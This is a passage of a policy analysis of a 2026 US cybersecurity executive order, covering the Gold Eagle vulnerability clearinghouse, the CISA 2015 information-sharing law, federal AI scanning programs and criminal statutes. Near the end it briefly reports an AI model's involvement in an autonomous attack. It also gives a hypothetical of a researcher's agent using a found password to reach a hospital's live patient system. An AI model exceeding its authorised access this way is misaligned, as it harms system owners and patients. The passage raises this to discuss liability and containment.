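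Some industrial systems cannot be patched, or can be patched only when a plant shuts down for maintenance. For these systems, Gold Eagle could recommend other protections, such as disconnecting the system from the internet or limiting which computers can communicate with it. CISA's table gives a rough idea of how much disconnecting a system helps. If a flaw is easy to automate and gives total control, but attackers are not known to be using it, taking the system off the public internet moves the deadline from three days to 60. Once attackers are using the flaw, the deadline is three days either way, because an intruder who gets into the internal network by another route could still exploit the flaw.

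All of this advice depends on knowing who uses the software. In the hypothetical case of the medical-scan library, hospitals could install a fix only after the makers of their scan viewers had built it in, and a hospital may not know that its viewer contains the library. HackerOne therefore wants the clearinghouse to rely on software bills of materials, which list a product's components. Gold Eagle could then contact the affected companies directly instead of publishing a general warning and hoping the right people read it.

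### Measuring Gold Eagle's results

A news search on December 5, 2026, found no figures from Gold Eagle on how many flaws it had received, confirmed or helped to fix. Gold Eagle had been public for almost five months by then.

Critics began asking for such figures within days of the launch. Moussouris's baseline would cover how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often the same kinds of bug return. HackerOne's list also includes the share of reports that turn out to be real and the share of users who install the fixes. Together, their proposals come to five measures:

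| Measure | What Gold Eagle could publish |
|---|---|
| Validation rate | The share of checked reports that describe a real flaw |
| Fix rate | The share of confirmed flaws that have a patch |
| Time to patch | The typical number of days from report to patch |
| Adoption | The share of affected systems with the patch installed |
| Recurrence | How often the same kinds of flaw reappear |

The confusion over Anthropic's numbers shows why "fixed" needs a clear definition. It could mean that a patch exists, that the case is closed or that users are safe, and each meaning would give a different figure. The ratio of patched to reported flaws can also mislead, because it falls when reports suddenly double and rises when they slow down, even if maintainers work at the same speed throughout. A fairer measure would count how many of each month's reports had a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days.

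Gold Eagle didn't record a baseline before its launch, when doing so would have been easiest. Anthropic's figures from May could serve as a partial baseline for open-source software. But the later rise in the share of vulnerabilities patched isn't necessarily due to Gold Eagle, because many of the reports were new in May and maintainers had had little time to deal with them.

Adoption is the most useful of the five measures and the hardest to collect, because private companies do not have to tell the government which patches they have installed. Federal agencies do, and CISA already has a dashboard showing the state of their systems, though IANS Research warns that it is only as good as the data agencies enter. CISA could start by publishing how long agencies take to install patches for flaws that came through Gold Eagle.

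## Deciding whether to share flaws with Gold Eagle

A company that has found a flaw can report it to the software's maker, CERT/CC, CISA, Gold Eagle, or an industry program. The order does not require it to report to any of them. If the flaw is in a single product and the maker responds to reports, the company should usually tell the maker first. Gold Eagle is more useful to a company with hundreds of AI-found flaws in many open-source projects, but that company should first find out who will see its reports and how the law protects it.

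### The four choices

Normally only the maker can write the patch, so it needs the details whatever else the finder does. Reporting to the maker alone limits how many people know about an unpatched flaw, but the finder then depends on one organization, which may be overworked or never reply.

CERT/CC and CISA are most useful when the maker doesn't respond or the flaw affects several makers. CERT/CC belongs to a university and CISA is a federal agency, a difference that matters legally.

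Gold Eagle is for flaws found by AI, especially large numbers of them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that it does not replace the usual ways of reporting an attack. If intruders have already used a flaw on a company's own network, the company may have separate duties. A 2022 law, for example, requires certain organizations to report cyber incidents and ransomware payments to the government.

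| Situation | Whom to tell first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw, and the maker responds | The maker | It can write the patch, and few other people learn of the flaw |
| The maker has been silent for about two weeks, or several makers are affected | CERT/CC or CISA | An analyst can find the right people and set a timetable |
| Hundreds of AI-found flaws in open-source projects | Gold Eagle or an industry program, once the terms are clear | Merging and checking the reports first spares the maintainers work |
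| Attackers are using the flaw on the company's network | The maker, and the usual incident-reporting channels | The company needs a fix and may have a legal duty to report |

A company can tell more than one of these, but it should tell each one who else has the report and compare their timetables. A finder that has promised a maker 90 days of silence could face a conflict if it then goes to CERT/CC, which generally aims to publish after 45 days. K&L Gates expects similar conflicts for companies that run their own disclosure programs.

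### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Three industry programs started within about a month of each other, shortly before Gold Eagle's launch. In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris finds that Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of them. The last column of this table is an inference from her short descriptions and Gold Eagle's functions.

| Program | Who runs it | What it does | Likely overlap with Gold Eagle |
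|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects | Coordinates the disclosure of flaws | Getting reports to maintainers and agreeing when to publish |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | Organizes findings | Sorting reports and merging duplicates |
| Lightwell | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Sells fixes | Getting patches to the organizations that need them |

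Akrites looks like the closest substitute for a company that wants to report open-source flaws without involving the government. The Linux Foundation already works with many of the maintainers who would receive the reports. Lightwell has income to pay engineers, which Gold Eagle lacks. But a company that wants everyone protected, not just IBM customers, should check that the fix also goes into the free version of the software.

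Moussouris doubts that another program helps if the aim was to reduce duplication. Her doubt is reasonable, because Akrites and Gold Eagle could both receive reports of the same flaw and contact the same volunteer. The programs could prevent this by comparing their lists of open reports, but each comparison would reveal unpatched flaws to more people.

The number of options is still growing. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* also mentions the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has announced AI tools for finding and patching flaws, and a California program for state systems and critical infrastructure that Governor Gavin Newsom announced in August.

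### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for companies that share. The press often calls it "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. The law allows private organizations to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the federal government.

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a malicious website or a technique that attackers use. A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or procedure that "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a threat or a security vulnerability, according to the definition quoted in Mondaq's *Critical National Security Law CISA 2015 Set to Expire*. Patches and firewall rules that block attacks both fit this definition. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* explains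 that the definition excludes measures that harm someone else's system without permission. A tool that breaks into an attacker's server would therefore not count.

For information shared as the law requires, a company gets four main protections:

- **Liability:** Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the information.
- **Antitrust:** Competitors can exchange the information without breaking the laws against collusion.
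- **Public records:** Journalists, rivals and others cannot obtain it through federal or state public-records requests.
- **Regulatory use:** Regulators cannot use it as the basis for enforcement against the company.

Sharing also does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a company's discussions with its lawyers.

The liability protection covers only the act of sharing a flaw. Suppose a bank reports a weakness in its own payment software, leaves it unpatched for a year and then loses customers' money to a thief. The customers could not sue the bank for telling the government about the weakness, but they could still sue it for poor security.

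The limit on regulatory use also has a gap, because agencies may use shared information when they write cybersecurity rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says banking regulators may eventually refer to Gold Eagle in their guidance on managing flaws. A bank could therefore be protected from punishment over its own report but still face stricter expectations because of what regulators learned from many banks' reports.

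The statute also allows federal agencies to use the information only for listed purposes, mainly defending computer systems and dealing with certain serious threats and crimes. Ordinary foreign intelligence work is not a listed purpose, which is some reassurance for companies worried about the NSA, provided their reports qualify under the law.

Companies have to remove personal information before they share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A hospital that reports a flaw in its scan viewer should therefore make a test file from invented data instead of attaching a patient's scan.

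### Whether the law covers a flaw nobody has attacked

On a plain reading, a newly found flaw that nobody has exploited qualifies as a "threat indicator", although the term suggests that an attack has to be under way. The statute's list of indicators includes "a security vulnerability", which it defines as a feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Requiring an attack to be under way would exclude most of what Gold Eagle is meant to receive.

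The government's older sharing program, Automated Indicator Sharing, is a worse fit. The Congressional Research Service quotes the program's definition of an indicator as something that suggests an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. A company that has found a new flaw in a video library has seen no such sign. Sharing the flaw could still be within the law, even though the program built to implement that law was designed for different information.

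Deciding how to send the report is harder than deciding what to put in it. To get the liability protection for sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. K&L Gates warns against assuming that a report sent through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the government. A company that used such a platform might still have some protection, because the law also covers sharing between private organizations. But if CERT/CC later passed the report to an agency, it would be less clear when the public-records exemption began to apply.

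Sending the report directly to CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, looks safer on this point than sending it to CERT/CC or the Treasury. It would be safer still if CISA confirmed in writing that Gold Eagle is one of the channels the law recognizes. A senior White House official told reporters at the launch that the 2015 law makes Gold Eagle possible. The administration evidently thinks the law applies, but the official's remark would not bind a judge. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still advised companies to consult lawyers if they were unsure whether the law fully covered their work with Gold Eagle.

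It is less clear that the law protects sharing scanning plans than sharing flaws. If two AI companies tell Gold Eagle which programs they intend to scan next month, they have not yet described a vulnerability or a defense against one. Competing companies might want legal advice before they divide up that work.

An infrastructure operator may also be able to use the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which K&L Gates recommends considering separately. Once the government validates a submission, the program protects it from public-records requests and regulatory use. The 2002 law behind the program has no expiration date, so these protections would continue if the 2015 law lapsed. The program suits a utility reporting a weakness in its own control system better than an AI company reporting a bug in a widely used library.

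None of this settles whether the finder was allowed to look for the flaw. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the main computer-intrusion law for good-faith security research. As K&L Gates notes, that policy does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and any administration can change it. A company that scans its own copy of open-source code faces little legal risk, but one that tests someone else's live system without permission runs a real risk of being sued or prosecuted.

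### What a contract could add

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contract terms or government policies could fill gaps in the 2015 law. Industry programs already depend largely on contracts and terms of use for confidentiality. For Gold Eagle, a company would want written answers to at least these questions:

- Which agencies, contractors and other participants can read the report?
- Can any of them use the flaw for a purpose other than fixing it?
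- Who decides when to publish, and how much notice does the company get?
- When does Gold Eagle delete the technical details?
- How quickly will it tell the company about a break-in?

The Software Engineering Institute's legal status complicates the question of who could read a company's report. The institute is a federally funded research and development center, an independent organization that works for the government under special rules. It must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private industry, so K&L Gates considers it a sensible place for companies' secrets. But it must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the Department of War, so a company has reason to ask whether that could include the contents of its report.

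A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, so it cannot stop a customer from suing. An agency also cannot use a contract to exempt itself from public-records law. If the company found the flaw in a supplier's product, an earlier nondisclosure agreement could forbid it to tell anyone but the supplier, and the 2015 law does not override such agreements.

### Two lapses and a deadline on December 11

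Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year term and has since extended it for short periods. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) covers the first revival, and Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the next. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the latest extension came with a stopgap funding bill.

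| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | The law lapsed after its original ten-year term |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It lapsed again |
| Early 2026 | Congress renewed it to September 30, 2026, and backdated the renewal to September 30, 2025 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to December 11, 2026 |

If the law lapses, its own terms preserve liability protection for actions taken while it was in force, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) explains. Reports sent during a lapse are riskier, because although Congress backdated its early 2026 renewal, it does not have to do so again. A company with an urgent flaw to report should not wait for Congress, since it can always tell the product's maker.

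At the launch in July, the senior official urged Congress to renew the law. "Without that reauthorization, this effort is fundamentally challenged," the official said, according to The Record.

Experience so far suggests that a lapse would hurt Gold Eagle without stopping it. CERT/CC was coordinating disclosures decades before 2015. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Gold Eagle is new and depends on those organizations, so a lapse would likely hurt it more than it would hurt an established group whose members already trust each other.

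### Rand Paul and the ten-year renewal

A long renewal has support from Republicans, Democrats, the Trump administration and industry. The White House was already pressing for one in May 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

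Paul wants the renewal to include an amendment against government pressure on social media companies. In an interview for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the amendment would make it illegal to restrict speech by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He especially objects to past work on online disinformation by the agency CISA. The Biden administration denied that this work restricted speech and said it had already ended the work.

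Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's top Democrat, said Paul had not allowed any long-term extension to move forward, and accused him of confusing the law with the agency. Peters is right that they are separate. Whatever the merits of Paul's amendment, reporting a software flaw does not involve asking anyone to remove a social media post. Paul's position makes more sense as bargaining, since attaching his amendment to a widely supported law could help it pass when it might not pass alone.

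Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. One does only that, and the other would also have backdated the protections and renamed the law. In September 2025, a House committee unanimously approved a bill with the same end date. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), the House bill would also require the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress every year on its efforts to explain the law to infrastructure operators, many of which have no cybersecurity staff. The full House had not voted on the bill by October 2026.

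Business groups then turned to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 groups asked the Armed Services committees on November 1 to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law. They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders needed legal certainty to share quickly. The House version of the bill included the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version did not.

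On December 8, House leaders introduced a bipartisan funding bill that would extend the law again, to March 19, 2027. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, is expected to take over Paul's committee when her party takes control of the Senate. She co-sponsored Peters's simple ten-year extension, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027 than it did under Paul.

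Daniel would prefer a medium-length renewal of the current text to give Congress time to update it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need, but he would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The White House has also prepared for the possibility that Congress will not act. A December 7 memo told regulators to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities and incidents and to encourage voluntary sharing, according to Geller (2026) in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Stan (2026) wrote in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that the effort is to last 12 months, during which agencies should propose ways to reduce the liability that can follow a report. Companies would still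 have to fix the flaws they reported. *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (The News International, 2026) described the memo as a temporary fix in case the law expires.

After a lapse, a memo would be a weak substitute. Regulators can decide to go easier on companies that come forward, which would help a bank or a power utility, but a memo cannot stop a customer from suing or add an exemption to antitrust law.

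### The risk of storing unpatched flaws in one place

Legal protection would not help if someone stole the reports. Moussouris calls the clearinghouse a potential "bug jackpot" because an attacker could break into it instead of a thousand separate organizations. Each report may explain where a flaw is and how to trigger it, and some may include a working exploit. Stolen reports would be most useful to attackers who lack a powerful AI model.

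The number of unpatched flaws an attacker could steal from Gold Eagle depends on how quickly makers write patches. If Gold Eagle received 20 confirmed flaws a day and each took 90 days to patch, it would hold about 1,800 unpatched flaws at any time. If each took 30 days, it would hold about 600. Gold Eagle could therefore reduce the danger by helping makers work faster, as long as it also deleted the technical details once users had installed the patch.

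Anthropic and CERT/CC already keep their own collections of unpatched flaws, but a copy at Gold Eagle would give attackers one more target. A collection drawn from many companies would also be more valuable to them than any one company's list. Sending out warnings would add to the risk, because every hospital or utility that learns of an unpatched flaw could leak it.

Officials have said little about how they will protect the reports. At the launch, Cairncross promised "processing and secure sharing", but SC Media noted the next day that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Two weeks later, the administration had still published no guidance.

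The government's security record is a reason to ask for more than a promise. Moussouris points out that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, disclosed in late November that an intruder had accessed a limited subset of its systems. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, does not connect that incident to Gold Eagle.

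Moussouris advises anyone running such a program to control access strictly and to plan for a break-in. Companies can also protect themselves by sending less at first. The product, the version and the affected function are often enough for an analyst to look for duplicates. Companies could leave out the names of their own systems and withhold the working exploit until an analyst asks for it and can receive it securely. This would slow validation, so it makes most sense for the flaws that would do the most damage if they leaked.

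## Defending federal systems, widening access to AI tools and prosecuting intrusions

Six of the order's nine instructions concern neither Gold Eagle nor the testing of AI models. CISA began its share of this work within days and did much of it in public, while the military and intelligence agencies have published far less about theirs. Small hospitals, banks and utilities have received most of their new help from companies and charities, and little of it is clearly linked to the order.

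### National security and military systems

Section 2(a) gave the Committee on National Security Systems until July 2 to prioritize the defense of computers used for intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* that Mythos had reportedly found flaws in classified US systems during an earlier government test.

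On June 12, ten days after signing the order, Trump reorganized the committee. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), it has four members, who represent the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA. Every agency that owns a national security system must follow the committee's directives. The NSA director can also send an agency an emergency directive when a threat is serious enough. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls this the committee's first modernization in over 35 years, and promises civilian agencies' national security systems a defense comparable to the military's.

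The memorandum set several deadlines for the committee:

- By July 12, revise its own operating rules.
- By August 11, issue a roadmap of priorities for the next year and set up a group to sort out which civilian systems count as national security systems.
- By September 10, decide which of the NSA's earlier binding directives to keep.

Agencies must also keep an inventory of these systems and update it every year. Without one, they could miss machines that need patching.

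All of these dates fall after July 2, so the memorandum cannot show that the committee met the order's deadline. Its main sections do not cite the order, and they mention AI only in the title of another memorandum. Trump might well have reorganized the committee without any worry about AI.

In NSPM-11, a memorandum dated June 5, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. In support of the order's goals, he also told several of these agencies to help AI companies secure their data centers and technology.

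The committee shares guidance through a partly classified portal for the owners and operators of these systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has issued a directive about flaws found by AI.

Section 2(b) gave the Secretary of War the same deadline for the department's own systems, but no directive issued under it has become public. The public evidence consists of a speech and an audit summary. In the Lexington Institute's *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026), Sutton, a senior cyber policy official at the department, listed three priorities for AI. The first was to adopt it quickly in the department's own cyber operations, where she expected it to speed up the detection of flaws. Her speech is consistent with an instruction to "prioritize", but it doesn't show that the department changed anything by July 2.

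On June 29, the Department of War's inspector general published a summary of lessons from its past reports on managing flaws and patches, to keep the department from repeating mistakes (DoW OIG, 2026). The inspector general could test section 2(b) by comparing how long the department took to install patches before and after June 2026.

### CISA's work for civilian agencies

At a conference in Baltimore on June 3, the day after the signing, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would soon issue binding directives on fixing flaws. He also said it would give federal agencies access to an AI platform "before the end of the week." According to Cybersecurity Dive, he told the audience that anyone who searched the order for CISA's name would find it throughout.

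CISA issued the directive, BOD 26-04, a week later, three weeks before the July 2 deadline. It moved so quickly that it had probably begun drafting the directive before Trump signed the order. This is the clearest case of an agency carrying out section 2(c).

MeriTalk also reported Andersen's promise of the platform, but neither outlet named the product, and it is unclear which agencies received it or when. Section 2(c) directed CISA to "establish or expand" programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. The platform could be CISA's main response to that instruction, or it could be only a subscription to a chatbot.

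GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by Congress's audit office, describes some of what such tools can do. Defenders have used machine learning for decades, for instance to analyze network traffic. Newer generative models can also look for flaws in source code and quickly sort through large amounts of network information.

More is known about CISA's use of Mythos:

| 2026 | What news outlets reported |
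|---|---|
| April 21 | CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, though other agencies were using it |
| June | Officials discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies |
| About June 10 | CISA received full access to Mythos Preview |
| July 6 | CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code |

Axios published the April report, and *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026) covered the discussions. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House a week after it got the model. According to Stanciuc, the July report relies on three people who spoke to Reuters. None of these accounts quotes an official announcement.

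In June, officials discussed scanning agencies' networks, which means checking running machines. By July, CISA was reportedly examining the government's own code repositories. That can reveal mistakes that no outside scan would find, but it doesn't cover the commercial software that agencies buy. Nobody has published how much code CISA has examined, how many flaws it has found or how many agencies have fixed theirs. CISA using the model is also different from giving other agencies access, which would let their engineers test their own systems.

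Agencies can also get advanced models through a FedRAMP-approved version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available there for government work in August, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). The service is for general office work and has no known connection to section 2(c).

### What small operators have been offered

CISA also had to "facilitate access" to security tools and services for state and local authorities and for infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". This wording does not require CISA to pay for anything or to supply a model itself. American Banker's headline *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* therefore overstates what the order requires.

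Community bankers were nevertheless pleased. They had worried about defending themselves against Mythos while the largest banks got early access to it. Rebeca Romero Rainey, who heads the Independent Community Bankers of America, thanked the administration for naming community banks in the order. Her association had also asked for a voluntary clearinghouse.

Four programs have started since August that could help the kinds of organization the order names:

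| Program | For whom | What it offers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON Franklin's rural water program | Rural water systems | Protection by security companies | Charitable grants, which the group was still seeking in August |
| Project Watershed 250 | Water and wastewater utilities in Texas | Security assessments, help with repairs and AI tools, for six months | The companies, which volunteer their services |
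| AI Cyber Defense Pilot | State, local, tribal and territorial governments, and infrastructure organizations | OpenAI technology for finding, checking and ranking flaws and helping to fix them | Unclear |
| Anthropic's critical infrastructure defense program | A small first group of providers | Claude models, Anthropic engineers and outside security companies | Unclear |

Project Watershed 250 has the most federal involvement. Cairncross announced it in San Antonio on August 31, after an attack on 30 water systems in 12 states. Texas Governor Greg Abbott called the attack Iranian-backed. A dozen companies appeared at the launch, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems. *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that utilities get the AI tools free.

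However, it is not clear that the Watershed 250 pilot resulted from the order. In *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*, Starks (2026) traced it to a series of state projects that the National Cyber Director's office had previewed after publishing its cybersecurity strategy earlier in the year. That office oversees the pilot with Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, whereas the order assigned CISA to widen access to AI tools.

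Its reach is also uncertain. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). The state's announcement gave an email address for interested organizations but no target for the number of utilities to help. Six months from the launch is the end of February 2027. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that officials will use the results to decide whether to expand the program nationally.

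The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, announced its pilot with OpenAI in early September. The center also runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments about attacks, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). The nonprofit is turning to OpenAI for new tools a year after it lost federal support in 2025, when CISA ended their cooperative agreement.

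Anthropic announced its program on October 8. The company said it had already offered models and technical support to more than half the states and to large infrastructure operators, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic did not say in that article how many states had accepted.

None of the four programs is specifically for rural hospitals or community banks, though OpenAI's Daybreak, which began in the spring, helps community banks among other groups.

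### CISA's retreat from free services

While these programs were starting, CISA was cutting other services. On September 1, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency's regional staff would stop offering six kinds of free review, including its Cyber Resilience Reviews, because of workload. Section 2(c) covers security "tools and services" in general, so ending free reviews works against it even if CISA provides more AI tools.

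By November CISA was also missing from a White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA has the regional offices and contacts that a program for thousands of small utilities would need.

In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act with two Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. Under the bill, CISA would buy AI services for infrastructure operators and help them find and fix flaws, giving priority to small, rural, nonprofit and publicly owned organizations. The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Critics of the Texas pilot had complained that it depended on volunteers and had no significant budget, according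 to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026).

Even if CISA spent the whole $100 million on the 7,400 public water systems in Texas, each would get only about $13,500 over five years, or $2,700 a year. AI companies usually charge for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a thorough scan of a large system can cost a lot. CISA would have to choose a limited number of operators or spend the money on software that many operators share.

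Access to a model also solves only part of a small operator's problem. In a 2024 survey cited by StateScoop, 80 percent of local governments that responded had fewer than five dedicated security employees. One person running all of a town's computers may have no time to act on a list of 50 new flaws.

Many break-ins also involve weaknesses that can be found without an advanced model. Texas Cyber Command says intruders in the recent water attacks disrupted industrial controllers that were reachable from the internet. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services and stolen passwords in February to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. A small utility might benefit more from a technician spending a day disconnecting its controllers from the internet and turning on a second login check than from a month of scanning.

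For this reason, the repair work in the Texas pilot looks more valuable than its AI tools. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) describes a similar approach by DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group with roots in the DEF CON hacker conference. The group wants to pay professionals to watch over rural systems, but its founder said the federal government would eventually have to step in.

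### Grants and hiring

Section 2(e) required OMB to determine by July 2 whether any federal grant program had money for "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". The order does not require OMB to publish its answer. The Congressional Research Service listed the task a week after the deadline but gave no result or amount, and no dollar figure is known for this part of the order.

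The wording also emphasizes detection, although maintainers need more help with checking and patching. A company building another scanner would fit the description in section 2(e), but a volunteer who needs a year's pay to repair a widely used library probably would not. OMB could still favor tools that both find a flaw and draft a tested patch.

Section 2(f) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) until August 1 to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for two-year terms. OPM had opened the program's cybersecurity role on April 13, seven weeks before the order, according to MeriTalk. The duties vary by agency, but those listed in the USAJOBS notice include planning and setting up security controls.

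Tech Force's only hiring target predates the order and covers every kind of job in the program. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reported that OPM set out to hire a first group of 1,000 people after the administration had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cybersecurity workers. That group would replace about 5 percent of those workers, and many of its members will not work in security. No announcement of an expansion after June 2 has surfaced, nor has a count of the cybersecurity specialists hired.

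CISA has a separate hiring plan. In June Andersen said the agency had begun to fill 329 "mission-critical" jobs and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to Government Executive's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told Congress that CISA needed about 600 more employees. CISA has to carry out many of the order's other tasks, so permanent staff there would probably help more with those tasks than two-year recruits spread across the government.

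### The three criminal statutes

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit another crime during a break-in. Trump named three statutes and added "all other applicable Federal criminal laws".

| Statute | What it forbids | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1028, on identity fraud | Making or using false identity documents, or using another person's identifying information to commit a crime | An intruder uses AI to sort stolen patient records and opens bank accounts in the patients' names |
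| 18 U.S.C. 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting into a computer without permission to take information or commit fraud, deliberately damaging one, and related acts such as extortion | Someone has an AI agent break into a utility's network and shut down a pump |
| 18 U.S.C. 1343, on wire fraud | Using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property | An intruder takes over a supplier's email account and has AI write false invoices |

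Prosecutors can add a wire fraud charge to a computer-intrusion charge when the intruder was after money. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution.

EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes section 4 as enforcement of existing laws. All three statutes apply whether or not the offender used AI. The order does not increase any criminal sentence, but it can change which cases investigators and prosecutors take up first.

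The priority is narrower than the list of statutes suggests. Suppose a criminal uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice on the phone and persuades the grandmother to send $5,000. That is wire fraud, but it falls outside section 4 because nobody broke into a computer.

Intrusions by AI agents that act on their own can be harder to prosecute. Kelley reported that one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack some weeks before OpenAI offered the models to the government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system that its user never meant it to touch, prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone committed the crime. Section 4 covers people who "employ" AI agents to reach data unlawfully, but it does not change the Act's requirement of knowledge or intent.

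It is unclear whether any prosecutor has cited the order in a case since June. Citations would be a poor measure of its effect on prosecutions anyway, because an indictment must allege a violation of a statute and need not mention an executive order. A better measure would be how many intrusion cases involving AI the Justice Department brought before and after June 2026, but Trump did not ask for that count in section 4.

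### What the priority means for security researchers

Section 4 applies only to illegal access, so it matters mainly to researchers who test live systems without permission. Prosecutors could already charge these researchers, and now have an instruction to examine break-ins that involve AI more closely.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers remains their main protection, and the order does not withdraw it. However, the policy concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and section 4 also names the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. Honest research should rarely violate those laws, because both require further wrongdoing, such as a plan to cheat someone. The 2022 policy does not protect extortion, such as threatening to publish a flaw unless the software's maker pays.

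AI agents make it easier to go beyond what a system's owner has allowed. For example, a hospital might let a researcher test one practice server, and the researcher's agent might find an employee's password there and use it to log in to the live patient system. If the researcher had limited the agent to the practice server and stopped it as soon as it strayed, it would be hard to show that the break-in was intentional. If the researcher had told the agent to get as far as it could, the case against the researcher would look much stronger, though the hospital might sue either way.

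Researchers can reduce this risk by getting written permission that mentions AI agents and lists the systems the agents may access. They can also block access to all other systems, instead of relying on an instruction in a prompt, and keep a complete log of what the agent did. The Attorney General could help by confirming that the 2022 policy applies equally when a researcher uses AI. This would cost nothing and would support the order, which relies on people finding flaws before attackers do.

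## Testing frontier models and giving the government early access

The order's two remaining tasks, in section 3, concern the AI models themselves. Trump gave officials until August 1 to build a test of how well a model can hack and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their strongest models early. The White House says officials finished the framework on time, but it has kept the text secret. In June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used a different power to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Many critics concluded that the "voluntary" review was in effect a licensing requirement.

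### From test to trusted partner

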